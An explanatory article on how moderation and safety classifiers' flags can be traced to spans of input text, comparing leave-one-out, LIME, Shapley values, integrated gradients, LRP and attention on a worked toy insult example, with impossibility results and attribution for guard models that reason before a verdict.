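# Tracing text classifier decisions to exact spans of the input: methods, tests and use in audit

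## What it means to trace a flag to a place in the text

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to a category. Online services run classifiers over comments, chat messages and prompts sent to language models to find text that is toxic, unsafe or full of personal data. When a classifier finds such text, it attaches a flag, and the service may hide the message, pass it to a human reviewer or act against the account.

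A flag normally applies to the whole message. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free moderation model, describes a typical output: an overall yes or no, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment and violence. The output also lists whether text or an image triggered each category, but it doesn't identify which words did.

People who receive a flag tend to ask which words caused it. The usual answer is a highlight, which marks one or more spans of the message by colouring them in or listing them beside the decision. A span is a continuous stretch of text with a start and an end position. There are many easy ways to produce highlights, but it is much harder to find out whether the highlighted text is why the classifier flagged the message.

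### From tokens to a flag

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of one, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. A neural network then mixes these lists over many layers, so that the numbers at one position come to depend on tokens elsewhere in the text. A last layer boils the result down to a single number per category, *z*. For a yes-or-no category the logistic function squeezes *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

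*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Statisticians call *z* the log-odds. A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a *z* of 3 gives about 0.95. Tracing is difficult because *z* combines the whole message into one number, which has no position in the text.

The score becomes a flag when it reaches a threshold. Moderation API's *flagging thresholds*, a page from a commercial vendor's documentation, gives 0.5 as the default and lets customers set a separate value for each label. The choice of threshold can change many flags. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used language models to label toxicity in 1.25 million news comments. The open model Qwen2.5-7B gave "toxic" a probability above 0.5 for 57.0% of the comments, while human raters had called 7.6% toxic. When the researchers raised the threshold to match the human rate, about half of all the comments lost their flag because of that change alone.

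A score's meaning depends on who built the classifier. Scores from Perspective API, the Google comment scorer that closes at the end of 2026, estimate the impact that readers would perceive, and a toxic comment is one likely to make someone leave a discussion (*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category.

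A high score does not explain a classifier's decision. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) illustrates this with calibration, the match between scores and how often they turn out right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 messages that score 0.90 for toxicity are toxic. That rate describes the messages as a group, but it doesn't show which parts of any one message affected its score.

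### Three claims behind one highlight

Suppose a moderation tool highlights the word "idiot" in a flagged comment. The highlight may mean that the word caused the decision, so a different word would have led to a different score. It may mean that the word violates the policy, or that a person would point to it if asked what was wrong with the comment. These three claims need different evidence. People confuse them, probably because all three are usually true of the same word in ordinary insults.

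The causal claim is about the classifier, and checking it means changing the text and running the classifier again, or looking inside the classifier. The policy claim is about a rule, so a reader can check it by comparing the span with the rule's definition, without running the classifier. For example, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines hate by a list of grounds such as race, gender and religion, and classifies hateful remarks about unprotected groups, such as chess players, as harassment.

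The claim that a person would point to a particular span has to be checked against human annotations, and because annotators disagree, the claim is incomplete unless it specifies which person. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between annotators for HateXplain, a set of 20,000 social media posts in which three annotators labeled each post and marked the words behind the label. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.49 on the marked words and 0.42 on the labels.

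Viewers may read still more into a highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list eight possible claims, including that the marked text supports the decision, that it would be enough for the decision by itself, and that it includes everything that informed the decision. The last claim is far stronger than the others. Someone who sees two coloured words in a long message will easily assume that the rest played no part, though often nobody has tested whether it did.

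Sometimes a classifier flags a text because something is missing, so no span can be identified as the cause. In an experiment from *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), the correct label depended only on whether a text contained the name "John". When the name was absent, its absence was the reason for the label, but the explanation method could only score words that were present. A filter that flags adverts for lacking a disclosure would raise the same problem.

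### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses separate terms for two of these ideas. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. For highlights, the common measure of plausibility is overlap with a human rationale, the passage an annotator marked as the reason for a label. Faithfulness corresponds to the causal claim, and neither term covers the policy claim.

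An invented case shows how far the two can come apart. A forum puts the author's name in front of every post, and the classifier reads both:

> grimlock77: what an idiot

A classifier flags a post that contains the word "idiot" and the name of an account, scoring it 0.93 against a threshold of 0.5. Removing "idiot" lowers the score only to 0.91, but removing the name and keeping "idiot" lowers it to 0.20. The training data contained hundreds of abusive posts from that account, and the classifier learned to associate the name with abuse.

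A highlight on "idiot" is plausible, since almost anyone would choose that word and the choice fits the forum's policy, but it is unfaithful because the word hardly affected the score. The faithful highlight is on the username "grimlock77". Only this highlight reveals the fault in the classifier, though it looks absurd and could be mistaken for an error in the highlighting tool. The classifier may well also flag the same account for posting "thanks, that fixed it".

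This happens in real classifiers. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, called the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but changed its answer when "they" replaced "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Mentions of protected groups can have a similar effect. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes how classifiers learn to treat these mentions as signs of toxicity, because hate speech often contains them, and then penalise neutral or anti-racist posts.

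However, a classifier does not necessarily use every pattern in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for surface cues that correlated with a label, then edited each cue out of real examples while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the prediction changed. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, they confirmed nine of ten candidate cues for BERT but only six for the related model RoBERTa, though both were trained on the same data. On a sentiment task they confirmed none. For the forum classifier, counting the abusive posts by grimlock77 in the training data would justify suspecting that the classifier relies on the name, and editing the name out and rerunning the classifier would test that suspicion.

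Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They also argue that people cannot test faithfulness by rating explanations, since anyone able to tell would already understand the model. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so some mismatch is inevitable, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

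Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for this. The explanation's scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model or its input. The interventions must also be of a kind included in the model's training. Without the second condition, the classifier's score might fall when words are removed only because the model was never trained on text with gaps.

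### "You idiot, you moron."

Even a faithful account of the classifier can leave open which span to choose. Suppose a toy classifier with a threshold of 0.5 receives the message "You idiot, you moron." Masking a word means replacing it with a neutral placeholder, which this classifier, unlike many real ones, handles properly.

| Text | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| You idiot, you moron. | 0.95 | yes |
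| You ____, you moron. | 0.90 | yes |
| You idiot, you ____. | 0.90 | yes |
| You ____, you ____. | 0.10 | no |

Masking either "idiot" or "moron" alone lowers the score by 0.05 and leaves the flag in place. Masking both lowers it by 0.85 and removes the flag, so the classifier needed only one of them. If the reason for a flag is a word without which there would have been no flag, neither insult qualifies, but if it is a word that is enough to keep the flag when the other insult is masked, both do.

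Coloured heat-maps give every word its own attribution score. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this assumes the parts of the input contribute independently. That assumption fails for the toy classifier. If it held, masking both insults would lower the score by 0.05 twice, to 0.85, but the actual score is 0.10. Working in log-odds does not help much, since adding the two separate effects on that scale still predicts about 0.81.

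Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that a word can be important in two ways. It is necessary if changing it would change the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction holds as long as the word stays. In "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should treat "women" as fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should also treat the word as far from sufficient, because mentioning women is harmless. The toy insults are nearly sufficient but not very necessary.

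Redundant evidence like this occurs in real systems. Brom tested a model that sorts Portuguese requests by intent. It classified a question about the time difference between California and New York with probability 0.997, and one word, "horária", accounted for almost all of that. It classified a request for calendar notifications with probability 0.9999, and removing any single word changed nothing. The two probabilities are almost the same, so they can't be used to tell whether a classification depends on a single word.

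The reason for the flag on "You idiot, you moron." could be "idiot" (span 4 to 9, counting characters from zero), "moron" (span 15 to 20), both words, or the whole sentence. Which of these gets highlighted depends on how the highlighting method is designed.

### Where the spans come from

The simplest way to get a span is a rule match, which searches the text for a pattern, such as a list of slurs or the format of a card number, and returns the position of any match. A post-hoc method takes a classifier trained only to classify and computes an attribution score for each token afterwards, by masking words or calculating gradients. Other models learn to mark spans from examples that people have marked. A general language model can also mark spans if its instructions tell it to judge the message and quote the words responsible. An internal probe is a small classifier that researchers train on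 another model's activations, the numbers inside its network, to find the tokens at which a concept such as "insult" shows up.

If a rule alone sets the flag, the text it matches is the cause. Other methods need evidence that the text they highlight caused the flag. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. A two-part system wrongly rates the review negative. The part that selects the highlight reacts to "Iran", but it marks "disappointed" because it was trained on human rationales, in which people avoid giving a country as a reason. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would flip the rating, but the highlight doesn't show this.

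Quoting has a similar weakness. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a fluent, sensible reason is evidence that a language model can write reasons, but doesn't establish what drove the decision. A probe establishes that information is present, but Madsen and colleagues note that it can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores that information entirely.

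### Who is asking

The affected user wants to know what to change or what to contest. If the service highlights only "idiot" in the toy message, a user who deletes it and posts again will be flagged again at 0.90. A useful answer includes a change that would lift the flag and the rule that the original text broke. Sometimes the service also has a legal duty to explain the flag.

A moderator has to decide, often in a hurry, whether a post breaks the policy. Highlighting the worst sentence in a long post saves time even if the classifier relied on something else. But when the classifier is wrong, a plausible highlight makes the mistaken flag look well founded.

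Developers want to know why the classifier made a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two possibilities, that the model focused on the wrong part of the input or that it drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. The forum's developers could address the first by removing usernames from the training data, but that would not help a classifier that reads "this traffic is killing me" as a threat. For developers, an unfaithful highlight is worse than none because it leads them to fix the wrong thing.

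An auditor cares less about one message than about a pattern across thousands, such as whether a classifier treats "you" or the name of a religion as evidence of abuse. Because one highlight cannot establish a pattern, the auditor needs either highlights that are faithful often enough to be worth counting or tests on edited copies of many messages. The classifier also must not change during the audit. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so an auditor who reruns a message flagged last year may be testing a different classifier from the one that flagged it.

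## How importance scores are computed, and what can be proved about them

The toy classifier scored "You idiot, you moron." at 0.95. The score was 0.90 with either insult masked and 0.10 with both masked. A post-hoc method has to turn scores like these into one number per word. Some common methods give each insult 0.05 and others give 0.425, because they define a word's contribution differently. What a highlight can mean therefore depends on the definition the method uses. In the formulas, *f* is the classifier's score. In the worked calculations, only the two insults count as features (the parts of the input that receive scores), and "you" is never masked.

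### Leave-one-out masking

The most direct method masks one token, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls:

LOOᵢ = *f*(full text) − *f*(text without token *i*)

Each insult gets 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The method needs only the classifier's scores, so a customer of a moderation service can apply it without access to the model's internals. It requires one call for the full text and one for each token, so a 30-token message takes 31 calls. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as prohibitive for large models. It is still practical for a short comment and a small classifier.

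Removing a token can mean deleting it, putting a mask symbol in its place or, as You and colleagues do, making the network ignore its position. Each option produces a different input, and the unfamiliar gap may itself move the score. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the gap by averaging. They compare two probabilities of a language model's response, one given the full prompt and one given a prompt in which token *i* could have been anything:

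Aᵢ = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token *i* unknown) ]

The lower probability is an average over the whole vocabulary, with each candidate token weighted by its probability in that position under the model. This needs access to the model's token probabilities and much more computation than a single mask. It also measures something slightly different, which is the effect of the original token compared with its likely replacements. In "You ____, you moron." a language model would probably assign a high probability to another insult in the gap, so the average would stay high and "idiot" would get a very low importance score.

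The main weakness of leave-one-out is that it handles redundant evidence poorly. A tool that highlights every word scoring above 0.1 would highlight nothing in the toy message, even though the classifier is almost certain of its label.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, masks many random combinations of words, runs the classifier on each masked copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results. It chooses the numbers φ that minimise

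Σ π(*z*) × [ *f*(*z*) − φ₀ − Σᵢ φᵢ*z*ᵢ ]²

where the outer sum runs over the masked copies *z*. The value *z*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is still in the copy and 0 if it is masked, and φᵢ becomes the word's attribution score. The weight π(*z*) makes copies close to the original count for more.

The toy message has four possible copies. If the full text has a weight of 1, each copy with one insult masked has a weight of 0.5, and the copy with both masked has a weight of 0.1, the best-fitting formula is 0.60 plus 0.20 for each insult present. With equal weights, the score per insult would be 0.425, and with no weight on the doubly masked copy, it would be 0.05. The score therefore depends on how much weight is given to copies that differ more from the original message, and the user has to choose this.

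The formula with 0.20 also fits poorly. It predicts 0.60 for the text without insults, which the classifier scores at 0.10. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, make the related objection that the copies LIME samples may all lie where the score barely changes, so that an important word gets no credit. LIME needs only the classifier's scores, which take one call per copy. Because it picks the copies at random, two runs on the same message can give different highlights.

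### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing the joint earnings of a group among its members. Applied to text, the rule starts from a fully masked message and restores the words one at a time in a random order. Each word gets credit for the change in the score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For a text with *d* words the formula is

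φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *f*(S and *i*) − *f*(S) ]

where S runs over every set of words that leaves out word *i*, |S| is the number of words in the set and *f*(S) is the score with only those words present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before *i*.

Two insults can be added in two orders. If "idiot" is added first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.90, a gain of 0.80. If it is added second, it raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95, a gain of 0.05. The average is 0.425, and "moron" gets the same. The two values add up to 0.85, exactly the difference between the score for the full text and the score with both insults masked.

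Leave-one-out gives such a different answer because the insults' effects overlap. Each insult alone adds 0.80, so the pair would add 1.60 if there were no overlap. The pair adds only 0.85, so 0.75 of the effect is duplicated. Leave-one-out subtracts all 0.75 from each word's 0.80, leaving 0.05, while Shapley's rule subtracts half of it from each, leaving 0.425.

When words work only in combination, leave-one-out errs in the other direction, overstating their importance. An example from You et al. is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Setting any one factor to zero makes the product zero, so each factor gets a score of 24 and the scores add up to 72. Shapley's rule, with zero as the starting point, gives each factor 8.

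The score of 0.05 is the one to use for a user who wonders whether deleting "idiot" would lift the flag, but 0.425 is better for a moderator who wants to see the evidence in the message, since a highlight based on 0.05 might omit both insults.

Shapley values need only the classifier's scores, but an exact calculation for *d* features takes 2^*d* of them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features. A 30-token comment would take more than a billion calls. In practice, tools sample some of the orders or use KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP fits the same linear formula as LIME, but with weights chosen so that fitting it to all possible copies gives the Shapley values. Sampling keeps the number of calls manageable but adds some random error. Many of the copies still have large parts missing, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that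 such unfamiliar inputs distort the scores.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient is the slope of the score: how fast it changes when an input number changes slightly. Gradient times input takes a token's list of numbers, its embedding, multiplies each number by its slope and adds up the products:

GIᵢ = *x*ᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

This method requires the network's weights, or at least software that can compute gradients through the network, so an outside customer of a moderation service can't use it. But it takes very little compute. One forward run gives the score, and one backward run, the same calculation used in training, gives the slopes for all tokens at once.

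The main failure of gradient scores is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so *x* gets a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if *x* were 0. Classifiers flatten in the same way when they are confident. The slope of the logistic function is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.0475 at *p* = 0.95. Researchers often compute gradients of the log-odds *z* to avoid the flattening caused by the logistic function, but the layers before it can saturate too.

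Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects slopes along a whole path. The path is a straight line from a baseline input *x*′, which stands for the absence of evidence, to the real input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the real text, and the integral averages the slopes along that path.

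For the toy message, imagine that each insult can fade in gradually. Let *a* be the strength of "idiot" and *b* the strength of "moron", from 0 for masked to 1 for fully present. The simplest smooth formula that matches all four known scores is

*f* = 0.10 + 0.80*a* + 0.80*b* − 0.75*ab*

The slope with respect to *a* is 0.80 − 0.75*b*. At the full text, where *b* = 1, the slope is 0.05, so gradient times input gives the same score as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients uses the slope along the straight path, where both strengths equal α. The integral of 0.80 − 0.75α from 0 to 1 is 0.80 − 0.375 = 0.425, which matches the Shapley value in this example.

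Integrated gradients and Shapley's rule can also give different scores for the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of zero and an input of *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, because the smaller value determines the output, while Shapley's rule gives each variable ½. They call the preference for either result somewhat subjective.

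A computer approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward run through the network. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which every embedding is zero. No real text has such embeddings, but they argue that the baseline works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. When they applied the method to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer required, they found that the network had wrongly learned to treat the word "charles" as a trigger for yes-or-no questions.

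### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as an amount of relevance and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. Each layer should hand down as much as it received. In a linear layer, unit *j* adds up contributions *c*ᵢⱼ from the units below it, and each of those units gets relevance in proportion to its contribution:

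Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × *c*ᵢⱼ / (*c*ⱼ + ε)

Here *c*ⱼ is the unit's total and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If contributions of 6, 3 and 1 make up a unit's total of 10, the units below receive 60%, 30% and 10% of its relevance.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations that this rule doesn't fit. In the attention step, each position takes in information from other positions. The softmax function turns raw scores into shares that add up to 1, and the network multiplies each position's values by its share. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers applied their rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the other large component of each layer.

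Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive a rule for every step. Where the network multiplies a share by a value, each factor receives half of the relevance:

R(share) = R(value) = ½ R(product)

For the softmax they use a linear approximation around the current input:

Rᵢ = *x*ᵢ × (R′ᵢ − *s*ᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where *x*ᵢ is the raw score, *s*ᵢ the resulting share and R′ the relevance that arrived from above. Some relevance disappears here on purpose. Softmax hands out equal shares even when every raw score is zero, so part of its output comes from no input in particular. Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers, pass relevance through unchanged, because a plain linear approximation would absorb about 99% of it.

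The procedure takes about as long as one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length of the text. It needs full access to the network and a suitable rule for each type of layer. Achtibat and colleagues tested LLaMA 2-7B on film reviews by deleting words in order of their scores and measuring how well each method separated important words from unimportant ones. AttnLRP reached 2.50, compared with 1.23 for integrated gradients, 0.12 for gradient times input and −0.01 for random scores.

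The main failure of LRP is that its scores depend on how the network carries out a calculation as well as on the result. You et al. show this with the product 2 × 3 × 4. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the equal split gives 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. They also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and computed its attention products in two orders with the same weights. The outputs were identical, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79.

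You et al. then trained BERT, an older and smaller transformer, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and measured how closely the scores from several methods correlated with leave-one-out scores. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Method | Single sentences | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

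CP-LRP is an earlier variant that sends no relevance through the attention shares. The low figures mean that none of these methods can replace leave-one-out as a way to save computation. They don't prove that the methods are unfaithful, because leave-one-out can itself underrate important words when a text is redundant. When You and colleagues removed words cumulatively from the long reviews, CP-LRP separated important from unimportant words better than leave-one-out did (6.75 against 3.14). Redundancy may well be the reason, since long reviews tend to make the same point several times.

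### Attention weights as a shortcut

Researchers disagree about whether the shares in the attention step, known as attention weights, explain a classifier's decisions. Using them as importance scores requires no extra computation because the network already produces them. As Shilpika and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights often agree poorly with other importance measures, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on how one defines and tests an explanation.

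Attention weights are also doubtful as explanations because attention is only one of the routes by which a token influences the output. Achtibat and colleagues add that the weights aren't tied to a category, so the same weights would have to explain both a high score for harassment and a low score for violence. Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights across layers to trace them back to the input, scored −0.64 in their deletion test on film reviews, worse than random. A version that also uses gradients scored 1.61. Attention may therefore be useful as part of a score, but the raw weights are weak evidence of what caused a flag.

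### Axioms and baselines

| Method | Access needed | Cost for 30 tokens | Score of each insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | scores | 31 calls | 0.05 |
| LIME | scores | one call per sampled copy | 0.05 to 0.425 |
| Shapley values, exact | scores | 2^30 calls | 0.425 |
| Gradient times input | gradients | 1 forward and backward run | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 20 to 300 such runs | 0.425 |
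| AttnLRP | whole network | 1 forward and backward run | depends on the network |

Disagreement like this is normal. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Since nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary classifier, theorists write down properties that a good score should have, called axioms, and work out which methods have them.

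Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. The Shapley values in the toy example, which total 0.85, meet this requirement, but the leave-one-out scores don't. Linearity requires that if a classifier's output is a weighted sum of two other classifiers' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Symmetry requires equal scores for words that play interchangeable roles. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a word that never affects the output.

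Shapley proved that, once *f*(S) is fixed for every set of words, his formula is the only one that satisfies all four properties. The toy classifier illustrates the proof. Its score above the baseline is the sum of 0.80 if "idiot" is present, 0.80 if "moron" is present and −0.75 if both are. By dummy and completeness, each 0.80 belongs entirely to its own word. By symmetry and completeness, the −0.75 splits evenly between the two words. By linearity, each word's score is the sum of its shares, so it must be 0.80 − 0.375 = 0.425.

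For methods that use gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues add implementation invariance, which requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same attribution scores. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy this axiom, but LRP does not, as the reordered product showed. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the axiom on the grounds that scores might otherwise reflect the network's architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients preserves symmetry. Averaging over several paths also satisfies their axioms, so they do not rule out Shapley values.

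All of these proofs take the baseline as given, but the choice of baseline can change the scores even when the model and its output stay the same. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the function *x*₁ × *x*₂ with both inputs at 1. Integrated gradients gives each input ½ with a baseline of (0, 0), but with a baseline of (1, 0) it gives 0 to *x*₁ and 1 to *x*₂, because only *x*₂ differs from its baseline value.

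In the toy message, likewise, the baseline "You idiot, you ____." gives "idiot" 0 and "moron" 0.05. Suppose the baseline is instead "You fool, you clown." and the classifier also scores it at 0.95. The importance scores must then add up to zero, and if the classifier treats the two insults alike, each gets exactly zero. These zeros are correct for a comparison with another pair of insults, but a moderator who sees an empty highlight is unlikely to guess that this was the comparison.

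Shapley values also depend on how a tool represents missing words. It can replace them with neutral filler regardless of context, or with text that is plausible given the remaining words. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only if the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence never are. They want every published attribution to state its baseline and how it treats missing features. For a moderation log, that would mean storing the mask or replacement text with the highlight.

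### An impossibility theorem

Satisfying the axioms doesn't make a score informative about what users want to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who looks at a feature's score and tries to infer how the model behaves near the input, for example whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased. They judge any rule for reading the score by two rates, each in the worst case over all the models in question. Specificity is the chance of answering "rising" when the output rises, and sensitivity is the chance of answering "falling" when it falls. For every attribution method that is complete and linear, they prove that

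specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin instead of using the score achieves 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. Shapley values and integrated gradients are complete and linear, so neither can guarantee a better result.

The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. Suppose two models each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the input, and keeps rising. The second model's output also starts at 0, but it climbs to 0.8 when the feature is 0.7, then falls to 0.5 at the input and keeps falling. Under completeness, the feature gets the same score, 0.5, in both models, though they respond to a small increase in opposite ways. The argument extends to many features by linearity, which Bilodeau and colleagues need only for models that add up separate functions of each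 feature.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models must include functions like the two above, as the class of neural networks of reasonable size does. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof also works for discrete features with more than a few values.

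A word that is either present or masked has only two values, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover masking. The same problem arises anyway. Compare the toy classifier with another one that reacts strongly only when both insults appear:

| Text | Toy classifier | Other classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Both insults present | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One insult masked | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Both insults masked | 0.10 | 0.10 |
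| Shapley value of each insult | 0.425 | 0.425 |

With a threshold of 0.5, masking "idiot" leaves the flag in place in the toy classifier but removes it in the other classifier. The Shapley values are identical, so nobody can tell from them whether masking the word will remove the flag.

The theorem rules out some common inferences. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as proof that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival.

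A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether importance scores are as unreliable on trained networks as on the networks in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. The experiments included no text, where users more often ask about removing a word than about slightly changing a number, so the results are a reason for caution with text classifiers but don't measure how well the methods work on them.

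Narrower questions can be answered reliably. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small change to the input, the plain gradient distinguishes a sensitive feature from an insensitive one without error. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. For larger changes, they recommend testing the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. In their example, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

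With text, the direct approach often takes much less computation. One extra call to the classifier shows whether masking "idiot" would lift the flag. Testing each word in a 30-token message takes 30 calls, and testing every pair takes another 435. The results hold only for the mask used, but they don't have to be inferred from a score.

Redundant features set a further limit when a developer retrains the classifier. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (leaving no pair unordered) when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. If "idiot" and "moron" nearly always occur together in the training data, one version of the classifier may rely mostly on "idiot" and an equally accurate version on "moron". A complete ranking that is faithful to both versions must order the words differently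 for each, so it can't be stable. Reporting the two words as tied avoids this conflict by giving up completeness. A computer has checked the proof in the proof language Lean.

### Classifiers that reason before the verdict

All these methods assume that a classifier reads a text and returns a score. Some classifiers are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict such as "unsafe". Each token they produce depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it, so the verdict may depend mostly on the model's own written reasoning.

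This creates a new kind of redundancy. Suppose the model has written "The user calls someone an idiot", and a researcher masks "idiot" in the original message but keeps the reasoning. The word still appears in the reasoning, so the verdict hardly changes and leave-one-out gives the original word a score near zero. Regenerating the reasoning after each mask would capture the full effect, but it requires a complete generation per word, and if the model picks its tokens at random, the verdict can change for reasons unrelated to the mask.

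Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the influence through the generated text instead. Their method, CAGE, applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated token, which yields scores for both the prompt and the earlier output. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1. The result is a graph whose links always run from earlier tokens to later ones. To find how much a prompt token influenced the verdict, CAGE multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds up the paths. If the matrix *A* holds the direct influences and *I* is the identity matrix, the total influences are

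*Y* = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹ = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

where *A* covers direct links, *A*² covers paths of two links, and so on.

In an invented example, a guard model reads a policy and the message "You idiot, you moron.", writes one sentence of reasoning and gives its verdict. Each part counts as a single unit.

| Source | Influence on reasoning | Direct influence on verdict | Total influence on verdict |
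|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| "idiot" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| "moron" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Reasoning | – | 0.80 | – |

The total for "idiot" is 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.45. The policy text would look more important than either insult if only direct influence counted, and almost none of the message would be highlighted.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using five underlying attribution methods. In one task, the models solved maths problems that contained irrelevant sentences, and explanations scored well if they spread their weight fairly evenly over the relevant ones. CAGE beat the usual approach, which counts only direct influence from the prompt, in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. This test assumes that the models used all the relevant sentences about equally, so it partly measures plausibility.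 In deletion tests on the maths problems, which don't rely on that assumption, CAGE won all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average.

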